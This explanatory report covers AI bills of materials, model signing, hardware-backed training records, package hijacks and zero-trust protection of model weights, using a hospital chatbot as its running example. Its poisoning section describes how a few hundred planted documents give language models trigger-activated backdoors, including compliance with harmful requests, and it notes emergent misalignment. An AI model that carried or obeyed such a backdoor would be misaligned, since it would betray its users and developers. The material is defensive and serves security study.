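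Friedman and Leiserson see problems with relying only on discussions of minimum elements or only on government requirements. Without demand from buyers, the discussions could drag on and become an academic exercise. If governments require AIBOMs before anyone agrees on the contents, vendors will have to prepare different lists for different customers and will probably oppose the rules. A requirement to keep records privately depends on the vendor's word, although contract law and penalties for false claims give it some force. They therefore recommend pursuing discussions and requirements together, on a fixed timetable. Their model legislation gives officials 540 days to settle the minimum elements and another 180 days to put an AIBOM requirement into contracts.

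The combined plan may still not give buyers the information they most want, because many of the largest commercial model developers treat their training data as a trade secret, according to the memo. Friedman and Leiserson would have suppliers record such gaps as "known unknowns", and hope that a widely used list would shift norms towards openness. But a supplier could meet the requirement indefinitely by marking the same fields as unknown. The companies with the most to disclose would also help to choose the minimum elements, and a new group would face the kind of pressure that kept the number of compulsory fields in SPDX low. A large government buyer could refuse to accept "unknown" for certain fields, but a single hospital probably could not.

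### What the rules require now

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has the broadest SBOM requirement, covering most hardware and software products sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Makers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 11, 2026, and the Act's main duties, including the SBOM, apply from December 11, 2027. The SBOM must be machine-readable and cover at least the top-level dependencies, the same depth as the 2021 US minimum. Makers must show it to the authorities on request but do not have to give it to customers. Prado and colleagues warn that a maker's choice of tool alone could cause it to break the rules unknowingly.

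The Act's SBOM duty covers the components of a product's software and does not mention models or datasets. A regulator might decide that a weights file shipped inside a product is a component. It would be much harder to argue that the conversations used to train the model are components, because they are not part of the product. A later section covers how the Act affects the way providers show that some AI systems meet the AI Act's security requirements.

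Medical devices have their own rules and fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM when they apply to sell them. The SBOM must list commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software, but the law does not mention datasets. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA separately asked makers of AI-enabled devices to describe their models and training data. The hospital's scheduling program would not normally count as a medical device, so neither the law nor the guidance would apply to it.

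US federal agencies used to have to obtain a form from software producers stating that the producers followed secure development practices, as Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew that policy on January 23, 2026, calling the old process "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), also known as M-26-05. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and they "may" write contracts that require a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, the contract should ask for an SBOM of the system as it runs.

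M-26-05 does not mention models or datasets, but agencies can set further terms for AI in their contracts. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, set October 19, 2026 as the start date for its AI-specific purchasing rules (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

The EU AI Act has the most extensive requirements for models and data. Friedman and Leiserson note that its Annex IV requires technical documentation of a system's software components, training methods and datasets, including where the data came from. This applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The documentation does not have to be an AIBOM or even machine-readable, so a maker could comply with a long written report that security teams could not search automatically. A hospital that wants a searchable list of models and datasets will usually have to ask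 for one in its contract.

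## How can a buyer check that the listed model is the one in use?

The AIBOM for the hospital's chatbot is the vendor's account of its own product. Without a signature or a tamper-evident log, an attacker could replace it with a false list without anyone noticing, as Radanliev, Santos and colleagues warn in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026). A list made in good faith can also be wrong about what is running, for instance if somebody installs the wrong file. To check, the hospital can compare its files with signed hashes. It can also ask for signed records of how the vendor made the model, preferably produced by hardware that the vendor cannot easily manipulate.

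### Signing the files

A large model usually arrives as a folder. The weights are split across several files, a configuration file describes the architecture, and a tokenizer turns text into the numbers that the model processes. A change to any of these can change the chatbot's behaviour, so a hash of the weights alone is not enough. The publisher can instead sign a manifest that lists every file with its hash, so that one signature covers the whole folder. The hospital then checks the signature and the hashes as it would for ordinary software.

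The model-signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, sets out a common format so that one tool can check models from many publishers. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) calls the project a crucial building block but says it needs other tools to track a model's history.

If the check succeeds, nobody has altered the files since the holder of the signing key signed them. The hospital still has to trust that holder to keep the key safe and sign the right files. It must also know whose signature to expect, because an impostor can put a valid signature on its own model. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers have uploaded models to Hugging Face under names that resemble those of well-known organisations.

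Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, spares developers from looking after long-lived keys. The developer creates a new key pair for each signing, proves control of an existing account, and receives a certificate that links the account to the key. Sigstore then records the details in its transparency log, Rekor, a public record that people can add to but cannot edit undetected. The log's operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. Changing an old entry would change that final hash, so anyone who had kept a copy of it could tell. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes.

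With the log, the hospital can confirm that it has the same version of the model as everyone else, not one prepared specially for it. The log does not prevent misuse. If a thief signs a malicious model through the vendor's account, the log records the entry like any other, and somebody at the vendor has to notice it. Meiklejohn and colleagues borrowed the approach from web security, where public logs of website certificates were introduced after the certificate company DigiNotar was hacked in 2011. A similar attack could easily happen to models. In 2023 researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, which could have let a stranger upload models in other people's names. A stolen upload token is not enough to sign as the owner, so users who checked signatures would have had a warning.

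A valid signature is evidence only of a model's origin. A publisher can sign a model that gives patients the wrong appointment times, or one whose training data somebody has poisoned. The next section covers poisoning.

### Signing each step of the training

The vendor's account of how the signed files were made could still be false. The vendor says that it fine-tuned version 1.1 of the base model on 40,000 conversations, but the hash of the finished weights can't show what went into them. With ordinary software, a sceptic can sometimes rebuild the program from its source code and check whether the result is identical. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, explain why this doesn't work for models. The same code and data can produce different weights on each run, partly because processors add long lists of numbers in parallel and the rounding depends on the order.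 Retraining a large model is also very expensive. Somebody therefore has to record the training while it happens.

Such a record is usually a signed attestation, a digitally signed statement about an artefact or process that others can check to see who made it and whether it has been altered. "Attestation" has a different meaning in conformity assessment. The open framework in-toto defines a record for each step, with the hashes of all its inputs and outputs. The project's owner also states who may carry out each step and in what order.

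For the chatbot, one record would show that the vendor turned a file of raw conversations into a cleaned dataset. The next would list the cleaned dataset, base model, training code and settings that went into fine-tuning, and the finished weights that resulted. A verifier checks that the cleaned dataset has the same hash in both records and that the hash of the weights matches the signed manifest. SLSA, a related OpenSSF framework, provides staged guidance on protecting the build process and a standard format for recording how software was built. Spoczynski and colleagues report that developers are beginning to use SLSA for fine-tuning.

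These checks show whether the records are consistent and who signed them. But a vendor that trains the model and signs its own records can record any hash.

Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues accept this dependence on the signer in *TAIBOM*. Their framework gives every dataset, code package, configuration and weights file a signed and versioned hash, and links the weights to the data and code behind them. It also links known software flaws to the models trained or run with the affected software. They compared it on paper with SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards, but did not measure the time or storage it needs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SPDX, which can already link a model to its training data, although it does not require that link to be signed. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no procedure yet for withdrawing signatures when a dataset turns out to be poisoned. For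 datasets too large to sign in full, they suggest hashing a sample, which would miss changes outside the sample.

*AIBoMGen* moves the signing from the vendor to a training platform run by someone else. The vendor uploads a dataset, a model and the settings, but cannot run its own code there. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs both an in-toto record and a CycloneDX AIBOM. In tests on a single computer with a consumer graphics card, hashing and signing took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The added files were small compared with the datasets and models.

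The buyer now has to trust the platform's operator, its security and the single key it uses to sign everything. The paper suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. Vendors also give up a lot of freedom. The prototype handles only classification and regression in TensorFlow, one of several machine-learning frameworks, so the chatbot's vendor could not use it.

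A record of the training data would be more useful if outsiders could query it. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers commit to their training data with structures such as Merkle trees, so that they can later prove whether a particular item is in the set. If a hospital's stolen patient records turned up in a popular web dataset, the hospital could ask a developer for such a proof about one of its patients. The proof would cover only the dataset the developer committed to, so the hospital would still need a trustworthy training record to know that the model was trained on that dataset.

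### Moving the signature into hardware

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area that runs code shielded from the rest of the machine and can report which code it runs. The processor hashes the training program when it loads. The program then does its work, hashes its inputs and outputs, and hands the results to the processor, which signs them together with the program's own hash. The signing key has a certificate from the chip's maker. A verifier checks the signature against that certificate and compares the program's hash with that of the published training program. If both are right, that program really ran and produced those values, whatever the machine's owner might have preferred. (The same kind of report can decide whether a server receives the key to encrypted weights, which a later section covers.)

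Researchers have built several prototypes for checking models. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses Intel's SGX, which protects a single program. Atlas, from Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel, uses the newer TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines TDX with an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor with its own protected mode. AICert, which Aguirre and Millet describe, uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records hashes of the software as a machine starts up but does not shield the program while it runs.

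| System | What it records | Hardware | Tested on | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICert | Training inputs, software and finished weights | TPM provided by a cloud company | Demonstration of fine-tuning | Not reported |
| Laminator | Dataset statistics, training, accuracy and single predictions | Intel SGX | Six small models for census, face and film-review data | At most 0.32% for training; 40% to 3,955% for one prediction |
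| Atlas | Each change to data or model, with a link to the previous record | Intel TDX | Fine-tuning of a language model and a search-ranking model | Under 8% for training |
| PAL\*M | Data processing, training, fine-tuning, compression, testing and chats | Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 | Language models with up to 8 billion weights | Under 11% for common operations |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Laminator and PAL\*M measured the overhead of hashing and signing for a program already running on protected hardware, so their figures leave out the overhead of the protection itself. Spoczynski and colleagues cite earlier work that put that overhead below 10% for fine-tuning models such as Llama 2, and they call their own measurements preliminary.

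Large datasets can cost much more. A dataset that doesn't fit in protected memory has to stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could alter it between the hashing and the training. The program therefore has to hash each record as it reads it. But training programs usually read records in random order, and a normal running hash would come out differently every time. Chantasantitam and colleagues get around this by attaching each record's position to it, turning the result into a large number, and multiplying all the numbers together:

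H = h(record 1, position 1) × h(record 2, position 2) × … × h(record n, position n)

The multiplication is done modulo a large prime, so H stays a fixed size. H is the same whatever order the factors are multiplied in, and including each record's position prevents the owner from secretly reordering the records. On BookCorpus, a large collection of novels, calculating simple statistics took 577 minutes with the hashing and 332 minutes without it. When the same dataset fitted in protected memory, the hashing took three seconds.

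The TPM has registers that hold a running hash of everything written to them. AICert writes the hashes of the training inputs to one register and those of the finished weights to another, then obtains a signed copy of all the registers. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* explains that AICert can certify only that particular code ran on particular data, and that somebody has to examine the code and data separately. Users must also trust the cloud company and AICert's own software. Aguirre and Millet overstate what the signed copy proves when they write that a verifier can use it to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The same article says that the project has yet to address the detection of poisoned datasets and models.

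These checks depend on the hardware keeping its signing keys secret. An attacker who extracts a key could produce a valid-looking report for a model that never ran. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that leaked keys would undermine the attestations, and leave that problem to the chip makers. Atlas and PAL\*M do not cover physical attacks, such as fitting a device between the processor and its memory. Research published in 2025 found physical attacks on this kind of equipment, which the industry calls confidential-computing hardware.

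Physical attacks are a particular worry when a buyer is checking a supplier's claims. A company that rents a protected server mainly wants to keep the cloud provider's staff out of its data, whereas the hospital wants to know whether its supplier is telling the truth. If the supplier owns the server, the party with a reason to cheat also has physical access to the machine. Putting the server in a large cloud company's data centre would help, but the hospital would then have to trust the cloud company.

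### A cheaper model under the same name

Suppose the vendor tested the fine-tuned chatbot with each weight stored in 16 bits but, to save money, ships a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. The AIBOM still describes the original. The compressed copy needs roughly a quarter of the memory and runs on a cheaper server, but it gets more questions about appointments wrong.

If the model runs on the hospital's own server, the simplest check, comparing hashes, catches this before anything is installed, because the compressed weights have a different hash from the one on the list. The hospital should repeat the check whenever the server loads the model, because somebody could replace the file later. Radanliev and colleagues' software records the state of a model before loading, while it runs and afterwards.

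A more determined vendor could sign a new list that gives the hash of the compressed copy under the old version number, so that the files match the list. If the vendor uses a public log, the log would show the second signing, and a customer could ask why it happened. The training records would not match either, because the recorded fine-tuning produced a different file. A vendor that signs its own training records could forge a new one, but to forge records from trusted hardware it would have to break the hardware. A vendor that compresses a model honestly can easily document it, since PAL\*M has an attestation for this step that covers the compression method and the hashes of the model before and after.

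The company behind the hosted model, which answers questions in the less common languages, could make the same substitution. The hospital sends text through an API and gets text back, so it has no file to hash. The company could publish a valid signature, log entry and hardware-backed training record for the full model while its servers ran the compressed copy. None of this evidence shows which file produced a particular answer. Aguirre and Millet describe a similar trick, in which a provider passes an audit with one model and then deploys another, and say that users would have no way to tell.

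The hospital could send the hosted model the same few hundred test questions every month. A drop in the scores would suggest that something had changed but would not show what. The test could also miss a switch to a good compressed copy, which might score almost as well as the original. Listing the model's hash in the bill of materials would not help, because the hospital never receives the model file and so cannot check it against the hash.

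The provider could let the hospital check which model it used by running the model in a trusted execution environment and signing every answer. In Duddu and colleagues' design, the signature covers the hashes of the question, the model and the answer together. Chantasantitam and colleagues add the earlier part of the conversation. The hospital can check the question and answer against its own copies and compare the model's hash with the one on the list, without the provider having to reveal the weights.

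The hospital would also want a hardware-backed test result for a model with the same hash, such as its accuracy on a published set of questions. It could then conclude that the answer it received came from the model that passed the test. Signing need not slow the chatbot noticeably, since a chatbot's answer often takes seconds. Duddu and colleagues' figure of 3,955% comes from a tiny census model that makes a prediction in less than a millisecond, while the signed report takes about 30 milliseconds. But an ordinary API doesn't return such a signature, and the hospital can't add one itself.

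### How many publishers sign their models?

Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads with their own keys. Studies from 2023 and 2024, which Meiklejohn and colleagues cite, found that fewer than 2% of its models used this feature. Those counts are old and concern a less convenient method than Sigstore's, so the share of signed models could well be higher now.

Experience with ordinary software suggests that optional signing tends to fail. PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, used to let authors upload signatures. Few did, users could not verify many of the signatures, and the maintainers dropped the feature in 2023. Maven Central, a similar collection for Java, requires every package to be signed. A model hub could make the same rule. Meiklejohn and colleagues released their signing tool as open-source software and were working to build it into existing hubs. Maruseac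 (2025), of Google's open-source security team, described plans to combine signatures, SLSA records and AIBOMs so that people could search for every model trained on a poisoned dataset.

The systems that record training are much further from everyday use. *AIBoMGen* describes its platform as unsuitable for production, Atlas is a proof of concept, and no third party had audited AICert when Aguirre and Millet wrote about it in 2024. A hospital buying a chatbot now can reasonably insist on a signed manifest for the models it runs itself, because the vendor can produce one with little effort. It will probably have to rely on its contract for hosted models.

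## What can a verified inventory say about attacks and behaviour?

Suppose the hospital's AIBOM is accurate, the signatures are valid, and the files on the server match the list. The hospital can still use the list to detect an attack only if someone discovers that a listed item is bad and publishes this in a form that a computer can match to the list. This works well for software packages, fairly well for model files that contain malicious code, and badly for models with poisoned training data.

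| Attack | Can an accurate inventory help prevent it? | Can it help find who is affected? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious release of a software package | Only if the installer rejects versions and hashes that are not on the list | Yes, by name and version |
| Model file replaced after publication | Yes, if the hospital checks the hash | Yes, by hash |
| Model file published with malicious code inside | Only if the list gives the file format and the hospital refuses risky formats | Yes, by hash, until somebody saves the file again |
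| Poisoned data that somebody has traced to a dataset or model | Yes, for new purchases | Yes, if the affected models' lists name it |
| Poisoned data that nobody has noticed | No | No |

### A hijacked package

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models through one interface. The chatbot's vendor might use it to reach the hosted model. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched each machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, encrypted them, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

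PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined the files. The first user report came 79 minutes after the upload. (LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI runs the site and gives a time for each step, so its figure is probably the better one.)

An SBOM made the day before would have listed an older, clean version and given no warning. A list prevents this kind of attack only if something enforces it. A lockfile with a hash for each package does this, because the installer rejects any package that doesn't match. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program and everything it needs, used fixed package versions and was not affected. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest, based on a comparison of the downloads with the usual rate of about 1,700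 installations a minute. It also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any release less than, for example, three days old. A cooldown would have stopped this attack without any inventory, although it can also delay an urgent fix.

Inventories were much more useful afterwards. A company with a current SBOM for every system could search them for the two version numbers. For companies without SBOMs, LiteLLM shared scripts that download and search the logs of every automated build run during the attack. Some of the companies at risk had LiteLLM only as a dependency of another package, such as a framework for building agents.

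Even a good SBOM could miss some victims. If a server installed the bad version at 11:00 and a clean one that evening, the attackers already had its secrets, but an SBOM made the next day would list only the clean version. The hospital therefore needs to keep its old SBOMs. An SBOM can also miss attacks that come through developers' tools. The LiteLLM team believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner in its release process and one of the SBOM generators that Prado and colleagues tested. Trivy was not part of the finished package, so LiteLLM's own SBOM would not normally have listed it.

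LiteLLM tightened its release process after the attack and began signing its Docker images. In October 2026 attackers got through again, using stolen GitHub tokens to push and approve malicious packages on both PyPI and Docker, as *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports. A month later somebody hijacked Microsoft's package for building agents and released two bad versions in about half an hour, according to *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

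### Matching components to known flaws

Packages have standard identifiers, so an inventory can be searched for a bad one. CISA names two common kinds. Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) is the naming scheme of NIST's National Vulnerability Database. A package URL (PURL) combines a package's source, name and version. For example, the PURL of the first malicious LiteLLM release is `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.7`.

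A scanner reads the identifiers in an SBOM, looks up each package in a public database of security advisories, and compares the installed version with the affected ones. Once the advisory for the March attack, PYSEC-2026-2, was public, a scanner could flag the package even if no one at the hospital had heard of LiteLLM.

A vendor can use a machine-readable Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement to report whether a flaw affects its product. The statement lists the product, the flaw and one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A vendor that chooses "not affected" should explain why, for instance that the product never runs the vulnerable code or that an attacker cannot control the input that reaches it. If the scheduling vendor marked release 4.2 as "not affected" by a flaw like Log4Shell, the hospital's scanner would drop the alert, but the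 hospital would have to trust the vendor's assessment.

A vendor needs to take more care with a malicious package than with an ordinary flaw. LiteLLM 1.82.8 contained a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the malware could run even in a program that never called LiteLLM. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the October release, version 1.107.0, also stole credentials through Python's startup mechanism.

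### A model file that runs code

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can call almost any function on the machine. An attacker can therefore add a command that installs malware when somebody loads the model, and the model may still answer questions normally. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, cites 2025 research showing that people still upload such files to popular model-sharing sites without the sites' security checks flagging them.

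Checking the hash catches a file that somebody has swapped since publication, but not malicious code that was there from the start, because the publisher's hash covers that code too. The Centre recommends formats that store weights without executable code, and says they rarely have significant drawbacks. Safetensors is a widely used example. An AIBOM that records the format makes it easier for the hospital to apply this recommendation to every product it buys, though for a model on its own server it could just look at the file.

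Once somebody has identified a malicious file, its hash is enough to find every exact copy. Saving the model again changes the hash, so a search can miss altered copies that still contain the code. A fairly simple repair is to convert the weights to a safer format, which removes the code that runs on loading without changing how the model behaves. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, but something else has to extract and run them. Several major AI libraries have also had flaws that let a specially made file run code, and an ordinary SBOM entry for the library is enough to find these flaws.

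### About 250 poisoned documents

An attacker can poison training data by putting text where a developer is likely to collect it, such as on public web pages. The model learns the attacker's chosen behaviour from this text during training, and the text contains no malicious code to find.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested earlier work's assumption that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, large models would be hard to poison because they train on so much text. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They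 mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in total, three for each combination.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Each model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger, and the attack's success was measured by how much the trigger increased the text's perplexity, or unpredictability. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and by the end of training the increases exceeded 200.

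Fine-tuning gave a similar result, which matters more to the chatbot's vendor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poisoned models did about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned one, so a buyer's usual tests would probably not have revealed the backdoor.

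The figure of 250 documents cannot be applied directly to a commercial model. The largest models today have far more than 13 billion weights, and the researchers inserted the documents themselves, without having to get them past a developer's filters. They tested simple behaviours: gibberish, a switch from English to German, and compliance with harmful requests. An attack that makes an agent take a particular action in a particular situation might need more data. Developers also train a model further to make it helpful and safe, and the study did not test whether a backdoor from the main training would survive that. When the researchers continued training one model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it. The results more firmly support the conclusion that a model can be unsafe even if only a tiny percentage of its training data is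 bad.

An AIBOM for such a model could correctly name every dataset and give a hash for each, but the hash would cover the poisoned pages along with the millions of harmless ones. Screening the data has limits too. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning it acts against its developers' intentions. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect alone can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean data.

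The name of a training dataset is not enough to predict how a model will behave, even if the dataset is known to be bad. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which training on bad material in one area, such as incorrect medical advice, leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Training on one 5% subset of the bad data produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while another subset of the same size produced them only 20% of the time. Two developers who each used a sample of that dataset could therefore list the same source in their inventories and end up with very different models.

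### What is missing for models

If somebody does find a poisoned model, every step of the process that worked for LiteLLM is harder, starting with identifying the model. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group recommends the same kinds of identifier for models as for packages. A PURL can point to a particular revision of a model on Hugging Face. But a copy uploaded under another account gets a new PURL, and compressing or fine-tuning the model changes its hash. A hosted model may have only a product name, which the provider can reuse for new weights.

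A scanner also needs a list to check the name against, and there is no widely used public list of known-bad weights or datasets. The G7 elements include a link to a database of known vulnerabilities, but somebody has to fill that database. Anyone can inspect the malicious code in LiteLLM and agree that it belongs on a list. With models, people would first have to agree on what counts as a flaw. A hidden backdoor clearly would count, but a tendency to get appointment times wrong in Portuguese might not, and a persistent user can get almost any model to misbehave.

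Vendors would struggle to write a convincing VEX statement for a model. A programmer can often show that a product never calls a faulty function, but a backdoor is spread across weights that the model also uses for ordinary answers. Vendors may not know the trigger either, so they can't easily show that no patient will ever set it off.

Finally, a poisoned model is harder to repair than a compromised software package. LiteLLM released a clean version within six days, and users could go back to 1.82.6 in the meantime. A developer can't delete the offending lines from a set of weights. It can retrain the model without the poisoned data, but that is slow and expensive for a large model, and everyone who fine-tuned the old version then has to repeat their own training and testing. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance, pruning, compression and further fine-tuning can reduce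 some poisoning, but they often make the model perform worse. The vendor could block the trigger if it knew what the trigger was. The hospital's most practical option is probably to switch to a different model.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the G7 agencies call an AI inventory "not sufficient" on its own and want to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Scanners and advisories already exist for software packages, but most of the work to develop them for model weights and datasets remains to be done.

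### Tracing the descendants of a bad model

An inventory can be useful even when there is no patch. Suppose a researcher finds a backdoor in version 1.1 of the chatbot's base model, which other developers have fine-tuned, compressed and republished many times. A program can collect every model whose records list version 1.1 as a predecessor, then every model whose records list one of those, until it finds no more. The hospital compares the results with its own AIBOMs and finds the chatbot, and perhaps also a letter-writing tool from a different vendor whose sales material never mentioned the base model. Without lineage records, the hospital would have to question every vendor or test every model for the backdoor. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, also argues that traceability shortens the response to vulnerabilities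 and security breaches.

The search can only identify systems that might have the backdoor, because further training may have weakened it in some descendants and a distilled model may never have acquired it. The hospital can still use the results to decide which systems to test first, and to cut off the chatbot's access to the appointment book until the tests are done.

Missing records are a bigger problem. If a model's record omits its predecessor, a search for that predecessor's descendants will miss the model and every model descended from it. Searching by dataset would be even less complete. Most of the lists that Erfan and colleagues generated named no dataset, so a search for a poisoned dataset would have missed any affected models those lists described.

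Critics worry that a list with no warnings will give buyers false confidence. In CSO Online's *CISA's AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues that minimum elements create visibility but not assurance, because they record only what the vendor says exists. The danger is greater for models than for packages. When a scanner finds no known flaws in the chatbot's packages, it has compared each one with a large database updated daily, but when it finds none in the models, it may have had nothing to compare them with. A model with a backdoor introduced through 250 documents could have a complete AIBOM and a valid signature, and the signature might make the list look more reassuring than it should.

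Gogia gives no evidence of how often buyers make this mistake, but a busy purchasing committee easily could. The critics are right that, until someone finds a fault, a clean list is almost no evidence about a model's behaviour. But without a list, the hospital would know just as little about the backdoor and would take longer to find the chatbot once the news broke.

Much of the risk comes from how scanners present their results, which is easy to fix. The report on the chatbot should give the number of packages checked and the flaws found in them, and mark the models and datasets as "not checked". If it showed zero flaws for these instead, the committee would probably take that as a pass and might not ask for tests of the model's behaviour.

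## How would zero trust protect weights, training data and model servers?

Both companies behind the hospital's chatbot hold things worth stealing. The vendor has 40,000 patient conversations, some with health details. The provider of the hosted model has its weights, and anyone who copied them could run the model without the provider's safeguards and without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

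Campbell (2026) points out in *Zero Trust for AI Systems* that NIST's guide to zero trust never mentions model files, the origin of training data or attacks on a running model. Security teams therefore have to work out for themselves who may request access to weights, training data and model servers, and what requesters must prove first.

### Requests from programs

Most of the requests come from programs, which need proof of identity other than a password and a phone. A workload identity is a digital identity that the computing platform issues to one running program. Suppose the vendor starts a job to fine-tune the chatbot. An identity service checks which machine the job is running on and whether the hash of its code is on an approved list, then issues a certificate that expires in an hour. The job presents the certificate to the gateway that controls access to the conversations.

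Short-lived certificates limit the damage from malware that steals credentials, as in the LiteLLM attack. A thief can use a stolen certificate only until it expires, perhaps 20 minutes later, while a permanent credential can work for years. Malware that stays on the machine can still steal the next certificate.

| Asset | Who asks | Evidence checked | Policy | Enforcement point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
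| Training data | A fine-tuning job | Job's certificate and the hash of its code | Read this dataset, for this job only | Gateway in front of the data |
| Training pipeline | An engineer changing the training code | Hardware security key, up-to-date laptop, a colleague's approval | No change runs until a second person approves it | Code repository and job scheduler |
| Stored weights | A model server starting up | Signed hardware report on the server's software | Release the decryption key only to approved software | Key service |
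| Inference server | The vendor's chat program | Account credential and recent usage | Text in and text out, up to a rate limit | API gateway |
| Logs | A security analyst | Identity and an open incident number | Read the relevant entries; edit nothing | Log store |

A training job with permission to read the conversations could also send them to an outside address. Segmentation limits this risk. The vendor divides its network into small zones and allows only listed connections between them, so the job can reach the data gateway and the weight store but not the internet. None of these checks covers the quality of the data. A contractor with permission to add conversations could add 250 poisoned ones, and the vendor would at best have a record of who did it.

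Anyone who can change the training code can alter or copy the model, so RAND wants two people to approve each change, with no way to bypass that approval. Logs need protection because intruders try to delete the evidence. The logs may also contain patients' questions, so an analyst investigating a slow server should not be able to browse them.

### Releasing the key to the weights

The provider encrypts the stored weights, so a thief who copies the disk also needs the key to read them. The server also needs the key each time it loads the model. In attested key release, a separate key service gives the key only to a server that can prove which software it is running.

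The proof comes from a trusted execution environment. When the server starts, the key service sends it a random number. The processor signs a report that contains this number, a hash of the server's software and a new public key, whose private half never leaves the protected area. The key service checks the signature, confirms that the number is the one it just sent (so that an attacker can't replay an old report), and looks up the hash on the list of approved software. If all three checks pass, it encrypts the weights' decryption key with the new public key and sends the encrypted key to the server. If an attacker has changed the software so that it saves a copy of the weights, the hash will be different and the key service will not send the key.

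Approved software can still have bugs, and an attacker who exploits one after the key arrives may reach the decrypted weights. Weights can also leak through the hardware. *CloakLM* (2026) describes how, in a rented data centre, another customer's virtual machine or a device tapping the connections could read weights from a graphics processor's memory without touching the software that serves the model. Access policies cannot stop this because the attacker never requests access. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw protected hardware as the next strategic step for securing weights, though RAND judged it not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

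### Which attackers would this stop?

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then described five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The first four levels each call for a stage of CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model, which runs from "Traditional" to "Optimal".

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Zero trust stage | One of the protections for weights |
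|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Traditional | Encryption and a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Initial | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Advanced | Even authorised staff work through restricted software |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Optimal | Hardware limits on outbound traffic |
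| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Optimal, as for SL4 | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Zero trust is a small part of what the levels require, since the higher ones also include background checks, guards and sweeps for hidden devices. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

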